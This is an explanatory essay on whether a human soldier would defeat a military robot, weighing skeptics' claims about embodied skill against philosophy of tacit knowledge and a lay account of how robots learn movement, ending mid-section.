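# Would a human soldier defeat a robot? The argument from embodied skill and the evidence

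## What do the skeptics claim?

Military robots are machines that do part of a soldier's work, such as scouting, carrying supplies, clearing mines or firing a weapon. People operate some of them remotely, and others choose their own actions to carry out an assigned task. American troops sent small robots into caves and buildings in Afghanistan in the 2000s, and the war in Ukraine has made military robots common. Officers, engineers and forecasters disagree about how far robots can replace soldiers. Some expect them to replace people on the battlefield entirely. Skeptics argue that close combat takes physical skill and quick improvisation, that no one can program these into a machine, and that a human soldier would therefore defeat a robot.

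The dispute involves four kinds of machine. An aerial drone is a small uncrewed aircraft; the first-person-view (FPV) type carries a camera and explosives, and its pilot steers it into the target by video. A ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle, usually on wheels or tracks. Ukraine's defense ministry counted more than 7,000 missions by ground robots in January 2026, according to 24ur's *Fedorov* (2026). Most delivered supplies and ammunition or evacuated the wounded, though some models have machine guns or grenade launchers. A humanoid has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. According to Parakilas's *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (2026), the American company Foundation has won $24 million in research contracts to try its humanoids with the US military, and two have reportedly been tested in Ukraine. An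 automated gun finds and tracks its targets by computer. The American C-RAM, described in Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), uses radar to aim a Gatling gun at incoming rockets and shells. It can fire without a person, but US doctrine requires a human operator to approve the target.

### The argument in five steps

No single skeptic sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from several of them, it runs as follows:

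1. Soldiers win close combat by embodied skill and improvisation.
2. Nobody can write these abilities down as instructions.
3. A machine can do only what its instructions specify.
4. So a machine will lack embodied skill and improvisation.
5. The side that lacks them loses.

Close combat is fighting at short range on the ground, including inside trenches and buildings. Embodied skill is the ability to do something well with a body, such as keeping one's balance under a heavy load or clearing a jammed rifle. Improvisation is finding an action that works when one has no rehearsed response.

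Step 4 follows only if "instructions" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. People who doubt that balance can be written down usually have in mind rules that a person could state in words or code, and philosophers have serious grounds for that doubt. But a robot's program may also consist of numbers set by training rather than written by a person. If those numbers count as instructions, step 3 stands but step 2 needs a new defense, and if they don't, step 3 is false of any robot that learns.

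Step 5 also has a gap. Machines without a soldier's skill might still win because they are armored, outnumber the soldiers, or keep working after being hit by a bullet that would stop a man. The skeptic has to assume that none of these advantages makes up for the lack of skill.

### The infantry's version

Infantrymen assert step 1, that soldiers win close combat by skill and improvisation, more often than anyone else. The British Army counts anything up to 150 meters as close quarter battle. In Forces News' *Do or die*, Colour Sergeant Gavin Dillon, chief instructor on the army's course for teachers of the subject, said that drones do part of the work but insisted that somebody will sometimes have to clear the ground "physically". Three in ten of the soldiers on that course, who range in rank from corporal to captain, do not finish it, which suggests how much there is to learn. A veteran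 of the 2006 battle of Ramadi, in Iraq, wrote in The National Interest's *Why 'Robot Wars' Might Not Be Our Future* that very little about clearing houses there would have seemed strange to soldiers of past centuries. Oleh Apostol, who commands Ukraine's air assault forces, applies the point to holding ground as well as taking it. Channel 24's *Без піхоти ніхто нічого не зможе зробити* ("Without infantry, nobody will be able to do anything") takes its title from his view.

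Lieutenant Colonel Ben Irwin-Clark, who commands a battalion of the Irish Guards, made this case in a 2026 interview with Business Insider, which Briefly's *Infantry will still be fighting in muddy holes* summarizes. He reckoned that about 80% of an infantryman's job is the same as in Napoleon's day: being fit and strong, surviving in the field, and digging holes. However much technology an army brings, he argued, the fight sooner or later ends with "two blokes in a muddy hole, slugging it out" with a billhook or a spade. This happens because each side loses its most advanced equipment through attrition and falls back on the next level down, until it is left with men on foot.

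Irwin-Clark does not oppose machines. Of the 300 soldiers in his battalion, 78 fly drones or teach others to fly them, as TSN's *Сучасна війна* reported from the same interview. His remark assumes that the robots will run out before the soldiers do, which is a point about supply and does not support the claim that skill cannot be programmed. If an army could replace its robots faster than its soldiers, the last fighter in the muddy hole might be a robot.

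A weaker version of this argument appeared in 2022, when the British Army was recruiting under the slogan "Nothing Can Do What A Soldier Can Do". LADbible reported Lance Corporal Amy Dixon as saying that the front line will always need soldiers because robots can't make snap decisions. But reacting quickly is one of the things machines do best, and the C-RAM gun is an example. It is unclear whether a machine's quick decision would be a good one in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

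### Davis and the limits of programming

Daniel L. Davis, then a major in the US Army, centered his case on that doubt in *Who decides* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007). He had fought in the Gulf War of 1991 and served in Afghanistan. At the time he was working on Future Combat Systems, an army modernization program that included several robots, so he knew the machines firsthand.

A newspaper article had provoked him. In it, Robert Finkelstein, president of the company Robotic Technology, said that between 2020 and 2030 a robot could be "cognitively as good as humans" at fighting. John Pike, director of the website GlobalSecurity.org, expected "virtually no humans on the battlefield" by the end of the century. Pike argued that robots do what people tell them, need no training, and can be repaired when damaged, with no funeral or letter of condolence.

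Davis called it delusional to suggest that algorithms might make life-and-death decisions within a dozen years or so. He also made a broader and more cautious claim, that it was "unlikely" that any robot or artificial intelligence could ever match a trained soldier in combat. He wrote that a machine cannot notice that something is wrong and act on it without orders. It also lacks intuition and mercy, in his view, and cannot grasp the purpose behind a commander's order and "use initiative outside its programming". Almost all of these are matters of judgment. Davis does not discuss balance, grip or footing, so he supports only the part of the argument that concerns improvisation.

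His best evidence is a story from Colonel Lee Fetterman, who was responsible for training and doctrine in the same program. Fetterman's men in Iraq had just shot two gunmen coming out of a walled courtyard and were about to storm it. They could hear women and children inside. Fetterman couldn't see over the wall, but he felt sure that no fighters remained. He told his squad leader to wait and went in with an interpreter. He found a woman, a toddler and a baby.

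It is a good example of a person departing from a drill for reasons he could not fully state, but it is only one case, and officers are more likely to retell hunches that turned out right. Fetterman's experience in Afghanistan further complicates the example. There he had a PackBot, a small robot that let him see inside a building before his men entered, and when it showed women and children, the men did not go in with grenades. The robot showed him what he had to guess at in Iraq, and a human still decided what to do with that knowledge. Davis accepts this use of robots but objects to machines that fight by themselves.

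Davis also makes an argument that does not depend on skill. He says that once enemies copy a new weapon, warfare returns to its roots, man against man. His example is the machine gun that Hiram Maxim showed to the British Army in 1885. Within five years half a dozen other European countries had adopted it, and by the First World War the British advantage was gone. The example hardly supports his conclusion. Once every army had machine guns, infantry on all sides had to fight under machine-gun fire, and no army went back to fighting without the guns. By the same logic, if military robots spread, both sides would have robots.

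### Sparrow and Henschke on bodies and heads

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke address what Davis left out. Crossing a forest or a ruined street in wartime requires constant judgments about how objects and surfaces will behave, which route is best, and what other units know and are trying to do. People make these judgments intuitively and often unconsciously, and Sparrow and Henschke write that such know-how is "difficult to render in algorithms". They quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who observed that AI had mastered nearly everything that requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. They think the success of aerial drones has hidden this gap, because steering through open air is comparatively easy and a drone has no objects to handle. Ground forces also have to haul and load ammunition, build defenses and clear buildings.

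The two philosophers conclude that if machines do the mental work of war better than the physical work, armies will automate the mental work first. Software will identify the targets, rank them and set the goals, and people will do the carrying and shooting. Sparrow and Henschke call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. They are arguing against the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who describes a centaur, a team of people and machines in which the human head is in charge. Scharre expects centaurs to beat both people and machines fighting alone, since people still make better decisions in complex and unexpected circumstances. Sparrow and Henschke reply that people overtrust a system that is usually right. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat is unlikely to overrule it, and in time soldiers will treat its advice as orders. Faster battles will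 also encourage commanders to defer to software, because one who stops to think may lose to one who lets the computer allocate targets.

The skeptics' leading civilian example is the Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm decides what to fetch and from which shelf, and a worker fetches it. The example illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence about combat, because a warehouse has level floors and known shelves, and no enemy is trying to jam the workers' handheld devices.

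The forecast is also weaker than step 2 of the skeptics' argument, because something difficult may still be possible. In 2023, Sparrow and Henschke were comparing the rates of progress in robotics and AI, and they limited their claim to the foreseeable future. If robotics caught up with AI, the need for human bodies under machine direction would shrink. Sparrow and Henschke also expect machine-led teams to defeat both autonomous weapons fighting alone and teams led by people, so they do not predict victory for the human soldier.

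### The opposing forecasts

*Ghost in the Machine*, a skeptical 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, collects several dated predictions of robot armies, and at least one of the dates has passed. In 2017 the British intelligence analyst John Bassett predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. According to the essay, the US military had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, while Replicator, the Pentagon's program for fielding large numbers of drones, was aiming for tens of thousands of machines. General Robert Cone suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030, and General Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, gave a similar figure in 2020 for the decade ahead. Finkelstein's prediction runs until 2030 and Pike's until 2100. Bassett's error about timing is poor evidence that robot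 armies are impossible.

The newer forecasts draw on Ukraine and are harder to dismiss. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the era of the foot soldier is nearly over. In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, Smith (2026) argues that a soldier attacked by an FPV drone now has very little chance of surviving, and that the soldiers who still hold ground hide in dugouts for months, alone or in tiny groups. This challenges the central premise of the skeptics' case, because if drones kill most attackers before they come within rifle range, skill in close combat matters less than it used to, whether or not a machine could acquire it.

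Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defense minister until July 2026, goes further. In September he launched a venture called the Army of Robots. According to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*, its targets are for a humanoid to kill an enemy soldier within six months and for robots to take a position without infantry within twelve. The same report adds that soldiers have still had to occupy the ground after assaults by ground robots alone. Fedorov first wants humanoids to do simple jobs, such as loading a machine gun, changing a battery or placing a sensor. The chief executive of a firm testing humanoids in Ukraine expects them to be used in war as early as 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). Fedorov is recruiting engineers and the executive has a product to sell, so both have reason to name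 early dates.

Other writers attack particular steps of the argument. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that if robots can be programmed to perform gymnastics routines, they can be programmed to fight. The comparison is weak because a gymnast repeats a rehearsed sequence without an opponent, so the performance is evidence of balance but little evidence of improvisation. The article makes a stronger objection to step 5, which is that rifles, grenades and bayonets were made to disable people and may do little to an armored machine. An essay from the Hoover Institution adds that robots feel no fear and need no sleep, advantages that human training cannot match.

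### Which robot, and which fight?

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different contests. For example, "a soldier would beat a robot" may be a claim about the robots of 2026 or about any robot that anyone could ever build. Davis made both claims in the same article. A humanoid falling over in a trial supports the first claim but is almost no evidence for the second, which requires a reason why machines could never acquire the skill.

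Scale also matters, because armies do not fight one-on-one duels, and the robot side of a real battle includes many people. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, points out in Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel* that a drone pilot with hundreds of kills relies on radio specialists, experts in concealment and people who dig the positions. Popular writing favors the duel, which is easier to imagine. In *I Know Kung Fu*, for example, Tangermann is increasingly sure that humanoids would win even with fists and feet.

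Some skepticism is specific to humanoid robots. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine and a co-founder of Foundation, argues in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that only a humanoid could use the whole arsenal, because military vehicles, tools and weapons all suit a human body. Parakilas doubts that humanoids will be practical soon, because wheeled and tracked robots are simpler, cheaper and lower to the ground. Though skeptical of legged robots, he thinks ground robots in general are developing rapidly. Someone who agrees with him could expect a soldier to beat every humanoid on the market without expecting the soldier to beat a tracked vehicle with a machine gun.

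The last ambiguity is who steers the robot. A person steers a remote-controlled robot from a distance over a radio link or cable. An autonomous robot chooses its own actions for a stated task, and a machine can be autonomous in one task but not in another. C-RAM, for example, aims by itself but waits for a human to approve firing. Davis's complaint that machines lack initiative applies to autonomous robots. The operator of a remote-controlled robot supplies the initiative but is not physically present. Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* reported that a Russian unit had released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking with no infantry. The footage alone could not settle whether machines can improvise, because the answer depends on how much of the attack people were steering.

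Whether an army should let a machine decide to kill is a separate question from whether the machine would win a fight. In Davis's article, Fetterman mixes the two in one sentence. He calls the decision to kill the function that robots cannot perform, then corrects himself and calls it the one "we should not allow them to perform". A reader can accept his moral claim that "men should decide to kill other men, not machines" and still expect the machine to win.

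## Can a skill that nobody can put into words be given to a machine?

Steps 2 and 3 of the skeptics' argument are that nobody can write embodied skill down as instructions and that a machine can do only what its instructions specify. Both ideas are part of a philosophical debate that goes back at least to the 1940s. Philosophers in that debate had good reasons to think that people can do things they cannot explain. Those reasons don't settle whether a machine could learn to do the same things, and the philosophers' arguments leave more room for that possibility than the skeptics suppose.

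### Ryle: knowing how and knowing that

In November 1945 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a lecture in London on the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacked what he called the intellectualist view, which holds that an act is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule and then applies it.

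He asked his audience to imagine a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player learns them all by heart. He still plays badly, and more facts would not help him, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or he sees it but cannot work out how to apply it.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. If every intelligent act required a person to consider a rule first, they would have to consider that rule intelligently too, because considering a rule can also be done well or badly. People can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one. They would therefore need a second rule about how to use the first, and a third about how to use the second, and would never act. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) restates the problem with an instruction manual. Anyone who follows the manual must already know what a screwdriver is and how to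 use it. If that knowledge consisted of more instructions, the reader would need instructions for applying those.

So some skills must work without the person consulting any rule, but a rule might still describe them. Ryle wrote that one can always explain, in principle if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thought recipes and manuals useful to beginners. The regress also does not arise for a computer, because a processor's circuits carry out an instruction without looking up another instruction on how to obey the first. Ryle was arguing against the idea that a deed needs an accompanying act of considering truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against stretching his argument to cover hidden mental states, and applying it to circuits would stretch it further.

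One of Ryle's examples is the training of an army recruit. Instructors drill him to march and slope arms until he can do it without thinking, much as a trainer conditions a circus seal. But they have to teach him shooting and map reading. Unlike the seal, he learns what a mistake is and how to correct it, so that he "becomes a judge of his own performance". Ryle does not discuss machines in the lecture and gives no reason why only a living thing could correct itself, though skeptics who think a robot repeats a fixed routine, like the seal, could quote the passage in their favor.

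### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. The term covers knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. In a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, called skill the classical case of "knowing more than you can tell", and his favorite example was riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, supplied the physics. A cyclist who is tipping over at an angle α while moving at speed v has to steer toward the side on which he is falling, along a curve whose radius r follows the rule

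r ∝ v²/α

Doubling a bicycle's speed makes the curve needed to stay balanced four times as wide, and doubling its tilt makes the curve half as wide. This rule is true but useless to a beginner, who cannot measure the angle, work out the radius and turn the handlebars before falling. People who ride well may not know the rule, or may have it wrong.

Polanyi explained this by how attention works. A skilled person relies on many small sensations and movements while attending to what they achieve together. Someone feeling his way through the dark with a stick at first notices the jolts against his palm, but with practice he feels the ground at the stick's tip instead. A pianist who turns his attention back to his fingers may be unable to play.

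In 1949 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary provided experimental evidence as well. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked, they could not say which syllables they were. Polanyi also described people who wear spectacles that swap left and right. They know exactly what is wrong with what they see, but for days this knowledge does not help them. George Stratton, who first tried inverting spectacles in the 1890s, could find his way around after eight days.

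All this supports step 2, at least for people. Polanyi also answered the objection that instructors who successfully teach a skill must be able to put it into words. He argued that the pupil has to discover by trial and error what the teacher could not tell him. This defends step 2 but somewhat weakens the skeptic's case, since it means that a skill can pass from one person to another without anyone stating it. A machine capable of trial and error might pick it up in the same way.

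Polanyi did not expect that. According to the philosopher Charles Lowney in *AI and Body Knowing* (2026), he thought tacit knowledge separated people from machines, which run on explicit principles. In the Duke lecture he allowed that a machine might work out the position and shape of every object in a scene from a pair of photographs, but he could hardly think of a use for such complicated information. Robots now use such measurements to avoid obstacles.

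### The Dreyfus brothers' five stages

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas to attack artificial intelligence directly. The US Air Force wanted to know how to train aircrew, and it funded a report on skill by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher at Berkeley. The report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), drew on flying manuals, interviews with pilots, research on chess players and one man's detailed account of learning to improvise jazz. It concluded that people start with rules and gradually stop relying on them.

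| Stage | How the learner acts |
|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognize without experience. A new pilot reads the instruments and moves the controls to match. |
| Competence | Recognizes recurring patterns and follows guidelines about them. The pilot can tell that the aircraft is close to stalling. |
| Proficiency | Sees the whole situation in the light of a goal, so that some things stand out, but still chooses the action by a maxim. A pilot who means to land ignores the terrain beyond the runway. |
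| Expertise | Sees the situation and knows at once what to do. Pilots report that they no longer feel they are flying an airplane, only that they are flying. |
| Mastery | Has the expert's abilities and, for a time, stops monitoring the performance altogether. |

The brothers reported that an expert pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing flies worse, much like Polanyi's pianist. They also cited an experiment in which 24 people had to choose which of four items they needed to turn over to check a rule. Twenty-two got it right when the items were envelopes and the rule was about postage, but only seven did when the same problem used arbitrary symbols. The brothers took this as a sign that people reason from familiar cases more than from abstract rules.

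But a pilot's observations of his own thinking are weak evidence of what his brain is doing, because people may follow rules without being aware of them. The brothers conceded that there was "no in-principle argument" that the brain could not store experience as abstract rules, but added that there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it did.

It is also unclear how many soldiers ever reach the fourth stage in close combat. Gerras and Hill (2025), who have both taught at the US Army War College, accept that some experts have remarkable intuition. They cite Gary Klein's research on firefighters, who match a new fire to ones they remember and quickly find a plan that works. But they also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who holds that such intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular, practice is plentiful and feedback is fast. These conditions are all rare in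 war, and a soldier who makes a bad decision may not live to learn from it. Gerras and Hill think a machine would survive its mistakes more easily. That helps only if it sends back a record of what went wrong before the enemy destroys it.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists had meanwhile run into the same difficulty. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but extremely hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa, is known as Moravec's paradox. Donald Knuth made much the same point in the remark that Sparrow and Henschke quote.

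Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. For example, planning a raid may be easier for a computer than crossing rubble to reach the target.

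Moravec's paradox supports the skeptics' view that physical skill is the hard part, but it doesn't show that it will stay hard. Moravec himself expected robots to match people within about half a century. His evolutionary explanation is also a problem for the skeptics, because evolution produced the sense of balance without anyone writing a rule for it.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Ryle, Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers all deny that people can acquire skills only by being told the rules. Ryle wrote that people learn how to do things through exercises, with criticism and examples to help them. If a recruit can learn to keep his footing under a heavy pack without hearing the rules for it, the skeptic cannot conclude that a robot is unable to learn it just because nobody can state the rules.

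In 1980 this was mostly a logical point, since the leading AI programs did rely on rules and facts that people had typed in. A neural network instead learns through training, which adjusts the strength of the connections between its many simple units until its outputs improve. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, compares this to a martial artist who follows his instructor's directions for months and then suddenly finds out how to put the power of his hips into a punch. The comparison is loose, because a network that recognizes words has not learned a physical skill. But it illustrates why step 3 fails for a robot that learns. Engineers write only the training procedure, which does not contain the finished skill. They often can't state the skill after training either, because, as Lowney points out, the layers between input and output are too tangled to break down into rules.

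Lowney thinks the success of neural networks strongly validates Polanyi. Their success does support Polanyi's account of skill, in which many small clues combine into a result that nobody can fully spell out. For the same reason, it is evidence against the distinction Polanyi drew between people and machines.

Driving is the clearest test. According to Lowney, Dreyfus held that computers could never drive cars because driving depends on skills that nobody can put into explicit instructions. Cars now drive themselves through traffic. Lowney thinks Dreyfus was "not really" wrong, since driving may be just as hard to reduce to rules as Dreyfus said. That is a fair defense of Dreyfus's description of the skill but not of his forecast, and a skeptic who says a soldier would beat any robot is also making a forecast.

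### Does a learner need a human body?

By 1988 Dreyfus had a better argument. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus granted that neural networks might do without rules and might even show that people act intelligently without a theory of the world. They suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how each behaves without forming any theory of physics. But they now doubted whether networks could generalize, that is, treat a new case correctly on the basis of old ones.

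A network has to treat new examples as the same type as those it has seen, but any set of examples fits more than one type. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, if each number doubles, or 14, if the gaps grow by two. People usually agree on an answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A designer can limit a network to certain kinds of answer, but the brothers argued that such a network reflects the designer's good sense about one context and will lack the common sense to cope with others. To generalize as people do, they argued, it would have to share people's needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body with the same "vulnerability to injury".

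Dreyfus left open the possibility of thinking machines. According to a summary of his *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he considered the research of the time fatally flawed and thought that human-like intelligence would require a body and a society more or less like ours. In a later essay on bodily skill, he went further and wrote that simulated neural networks have some of the crucial structural features of that skill.

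How much the argument matters depends on whether a robot needs to generalize as people do. It does not seem to need this to keep its footing. A soldier treats a rotten floorboard and a loose slab alike because either may give way under him. A robot half his weight could safely cross some boards that he could not, so it would sometimes be wrong if it sorted floors exactly as he does. It can learn from whether the floor holds, because engineers can count a fall as an error in training whether or not the robot fears pain. Gerras and Hill say that people who expect AI to fail because it will never do things our way are confusing "ways for ends", and they are surely right about balance.

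The argument is much stronger where what counts as the same depends on human purposes. Two men who look nothing alike may both be surrendering, and a robot that misjudges one of them gets no physical sign of its mistake, such as a fall or collision. It could learn from people's verdicts on recorded cases, but the Dreyfus brothers expected this kind of secondhand judgment to fail in a new context. Their worry resembles the modern problem of distribution shift, where a system meets situations unlike those it was trained on.

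Even here, it is doubtful that the machine's problem is the lack of a body. In *The New Orthodoxy*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (2008) replied to Dreyfus that people learn most of their way of seeing the world through language and the company of others. In tests of conversation, judges could not tell color-blind people from people with normal color vision, because the color-blind had spent their lives among others who talk about color. Dreyfus and others disputed what such tests prove. The tests involve only talk, and a soldier has to act. But they are some evidence that a person can learn much of what a society knows without having quite the same body as its other members.

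### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins thought that Polanyi had used the term "tacit knowledge" for several different things. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates three kinds according to what keeps people from putting them into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, for example because they are keeping it secret or because an expert doesn't realize that a beginner needs to be told. Collins found it in the 1970s among British scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reports that none of them succeeded from written sources alone. One wire had to be short, and some builders got it right by copying a working laser, without knowing that the wire's length mattered.

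Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot explain, such as staying upright on a bicycle. Collins attributes this to human limits. If bicycles fell over very slowly, as they would on an asteroid with weak gravity, people could ride by following written rules, much as they do when assembling flat-pack furniture. Engineers have built a machine that balances on a bicycle, and Collins says it uses gyroscopes and feedback. The engineers did not have to account for the fact that people ride best when they are not thinking about it.

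Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in it. Collins's example is riding the same bicycle in traffic, where cyclists in China and America have to follow different conventions, many of them unwritten, about who gives way and what a glance or a swerve means. Collins believes that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

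*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins is describing the task rather than what a person knows. On his account, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit once a robot can ride, even though nothing about the cyclist has changed. The objection seems right as a criticism of his theory of knowledge, but a prediction about combat depends on whether the robot can do the task. If a robot can keep its balance, a soldier gains no advantage from the fact that it doesn't know how to balance in the sense that he does.

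### One soldier in a dark building

A soldier who follows three others through the door of an unlit house relies on all three kinds of tacit knowledge within a few seconds.

The soldier's squad might have a drill that is in no manual. For example, the second man might always wait half a beat when a door opens inward, because someone once got stuck behind it. This is relational knowledge. Engineers could learn it by filming the squad or asking the right question, although, like the laser builders, they might not know what to ask. Such knowledge makes a robot harder to design, but it is not a barrier in principle.

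The soldier then steps over a broken chair with 30 kilograms on his back and keeps his rifle level while the floor shifts. This is somatic knowledge. In principle it gives the skeptics their weakest support, even though their language about the body sounds most convincing here, because staying upright depends on physics and a machine can learn from the same falls. Such a machine may still be very difficult to build. Lowney raised a harder case against Collins, that of a fighter whose body responds well to a strike it has never met. Collins answered that a martial artist could also win by using a baseball bat, but that this would not be a right move, and what counts as right is a collective matter. This answer fits war poorly, because a soldier may well use the bat. Without the rules of the sport, much of what remains is somatic skill and improvisation.

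A soldier in a house sees a man at the end of the hall raise one hand. The man might be surrendering, signaling to someone behind him to stop, shielding his eyes from the light on the soldier's rifle, or about to throw something. Collins calls an action polimorphic when people perform it with different movements on different occasions, and the same movement can also amount to different actions. His example is a signature, which may pay a bill, finish a love letter or hand a country over to a foreign power. Surrender can also take different forms, such as raising one's hands, lying down or shouting from another room. A catalog of arm positions is therefore not enough to interpret the raised hand, because the soldier has to know what people in that house, at that point in that war, are likely to mean.

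This collective knowledge is the skeptic's strongest argument, though not a conclusive one. In 2008 Collins thought that no foreseeable machine could ride a bicycle in traffic according to local custom, but self-driving cars have since learned a good deal of local custom. They learned it among drivers who mostly want to avoid a crash, whereas an enemy may use a convention to deceive. A soldier may lack local knowledge too, because he may be thousands of miles from the society he grew up in. On Collins's own account, he would then have to learn how the local people behave, as an American cyclist would in China. But he and the man in the hall both fear dying and have spent a lifetime reading other people's faces.

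The skeptic's strongest argument is therefore about judgment, and judgment does not always decide who wins. A robot that shot everyone who raised a hand would kill people who were trying to surrender, but it might still clear the house. Poor judgment would make it lose only if the mistake helped the enemy, such as accepting a false surrender or firing on a soldier from its own side.

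## How do robots learn movements that nobody programmed?

A learning robot's movements come from a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which training sets. Roboticists call the function a policy. It takes an observation o, meaning whatever the robot's sensors report at one instant, and returns an action a:

a = π(o)

*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of this kind for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in readings such as the robot's joint positions and returns a target position for each joint. A simple controller then pushes each joint toward its target, with more force the further the joint has to go. None of the numbers in the policy stands for "take a step" or "keep your balance".

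### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning finds good values for the numbers by trial and error. After every action, a scoring rule written by the engineers produces a reward, which is just a number. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. E is the average over many attempts, because chance makes each one turn out differently. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes early rewards count more than late ones. If γ is 0.99 and the robot acts 50 times a second, a reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

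To raise this total, the software adds a little randomness to the policy's actions, so the robot does slightly different things in similar situations. It then compares the result of each attempt with the usual result from the same situation, and adjusts the policy's numbers to make the action more likely if the result was better and less likely if it was worse. Each adjustment is small, because a large one could ruin what already works.

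People still contribute knowledge through the scoring rule. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, trained a policy to fly a simulated fighter. Their simulator gave a reward only when the aircraft was close to its opponent and pointing almost straight at it, which an untrained policy rarely achieves, so they added smaller rewards based on expert knowledge of air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that such added rewards often encourage unintended behavior. They preferred to start their own policies on an easier task and make it harder in stages.

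The scoring rule specifies what counts as success, but it does not contain the movement. A skeptic could still call it a set of instructions, but an instructor who tells a recruit only whether he fell has not told him how to stand.

### Thousands of simulated robots

Robots do most of their practice in a physics simulator, because a real robot would wear out long before it had fallen often enough to learn. Yin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on a single graphics card. Even if the simulation ran only at real-time speed, the robots would together gather more than an hour of experience every second.

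A simulator never matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, the battery heavier, or the motors slower to respond. A policy that depends on one exact value for any of these will fail on the real machine. To prevent this, engineers give each simulated robot slightly different physics, varying friction, mass and the delay between a command and the movement. Policies that work across the whole range then score better, so training favors them. Yin and colleagues varied the contact materials and the position of the torso's center of mass, and pushed the simulated robots at irregular intervals.

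After training, engineers copy the finished numbers to the real robot's computer. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) did this with a racing drone in *MonoRace*. During training, they varied dozens of physical quantities by 40% or more for most of their policies. The real drone's course times closely matched the simulated average, and it stayed stable on its fastest lap even when the measured forces went beyond the range used to test the policies. The simulator was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The most reliable policy succeeded on 88.4% of 43 real flights.

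### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, either wearing a motion-capture suit or steering the robot, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the person's. This often takes far less practice than trial and error. Many robot foundation models, the large networks that control arms and hands, learn mostly this way.

Its weakness is that small errors compound. Suppose that a policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and that each mistake takes it somewhere the teacher never went. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, so it keeps going wrong. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and the task has T steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

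εT²/2

as long as errors are rare. A task of 100 steps will contain about 5 bad ones, and a task of 200 steps about 19. Doubling the length has nearly quadrupled the damage. This is a pessimistic case, since a policy may recover from some of its mistakes by luck.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. They let the policy act, recorded the situations it reached, asked the teacher what to do in each one, and added the answers to the training data. Yin and colleagues cite this method for one stage of their work. The teacher in that stage is another policy, so it can supply any number of answers, whereas a human expert would soon tire.

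Another remedy is to combine demonstrations with trial and error. Yin and colleagues recorded professional boxers and, after adding mirror images, had about 30 minutes of motion. They then rewarded a simulated robot for staying close to the recorded movements, so that it could discover how to return when it drifted away.

### A humanoid that stays up after a shove

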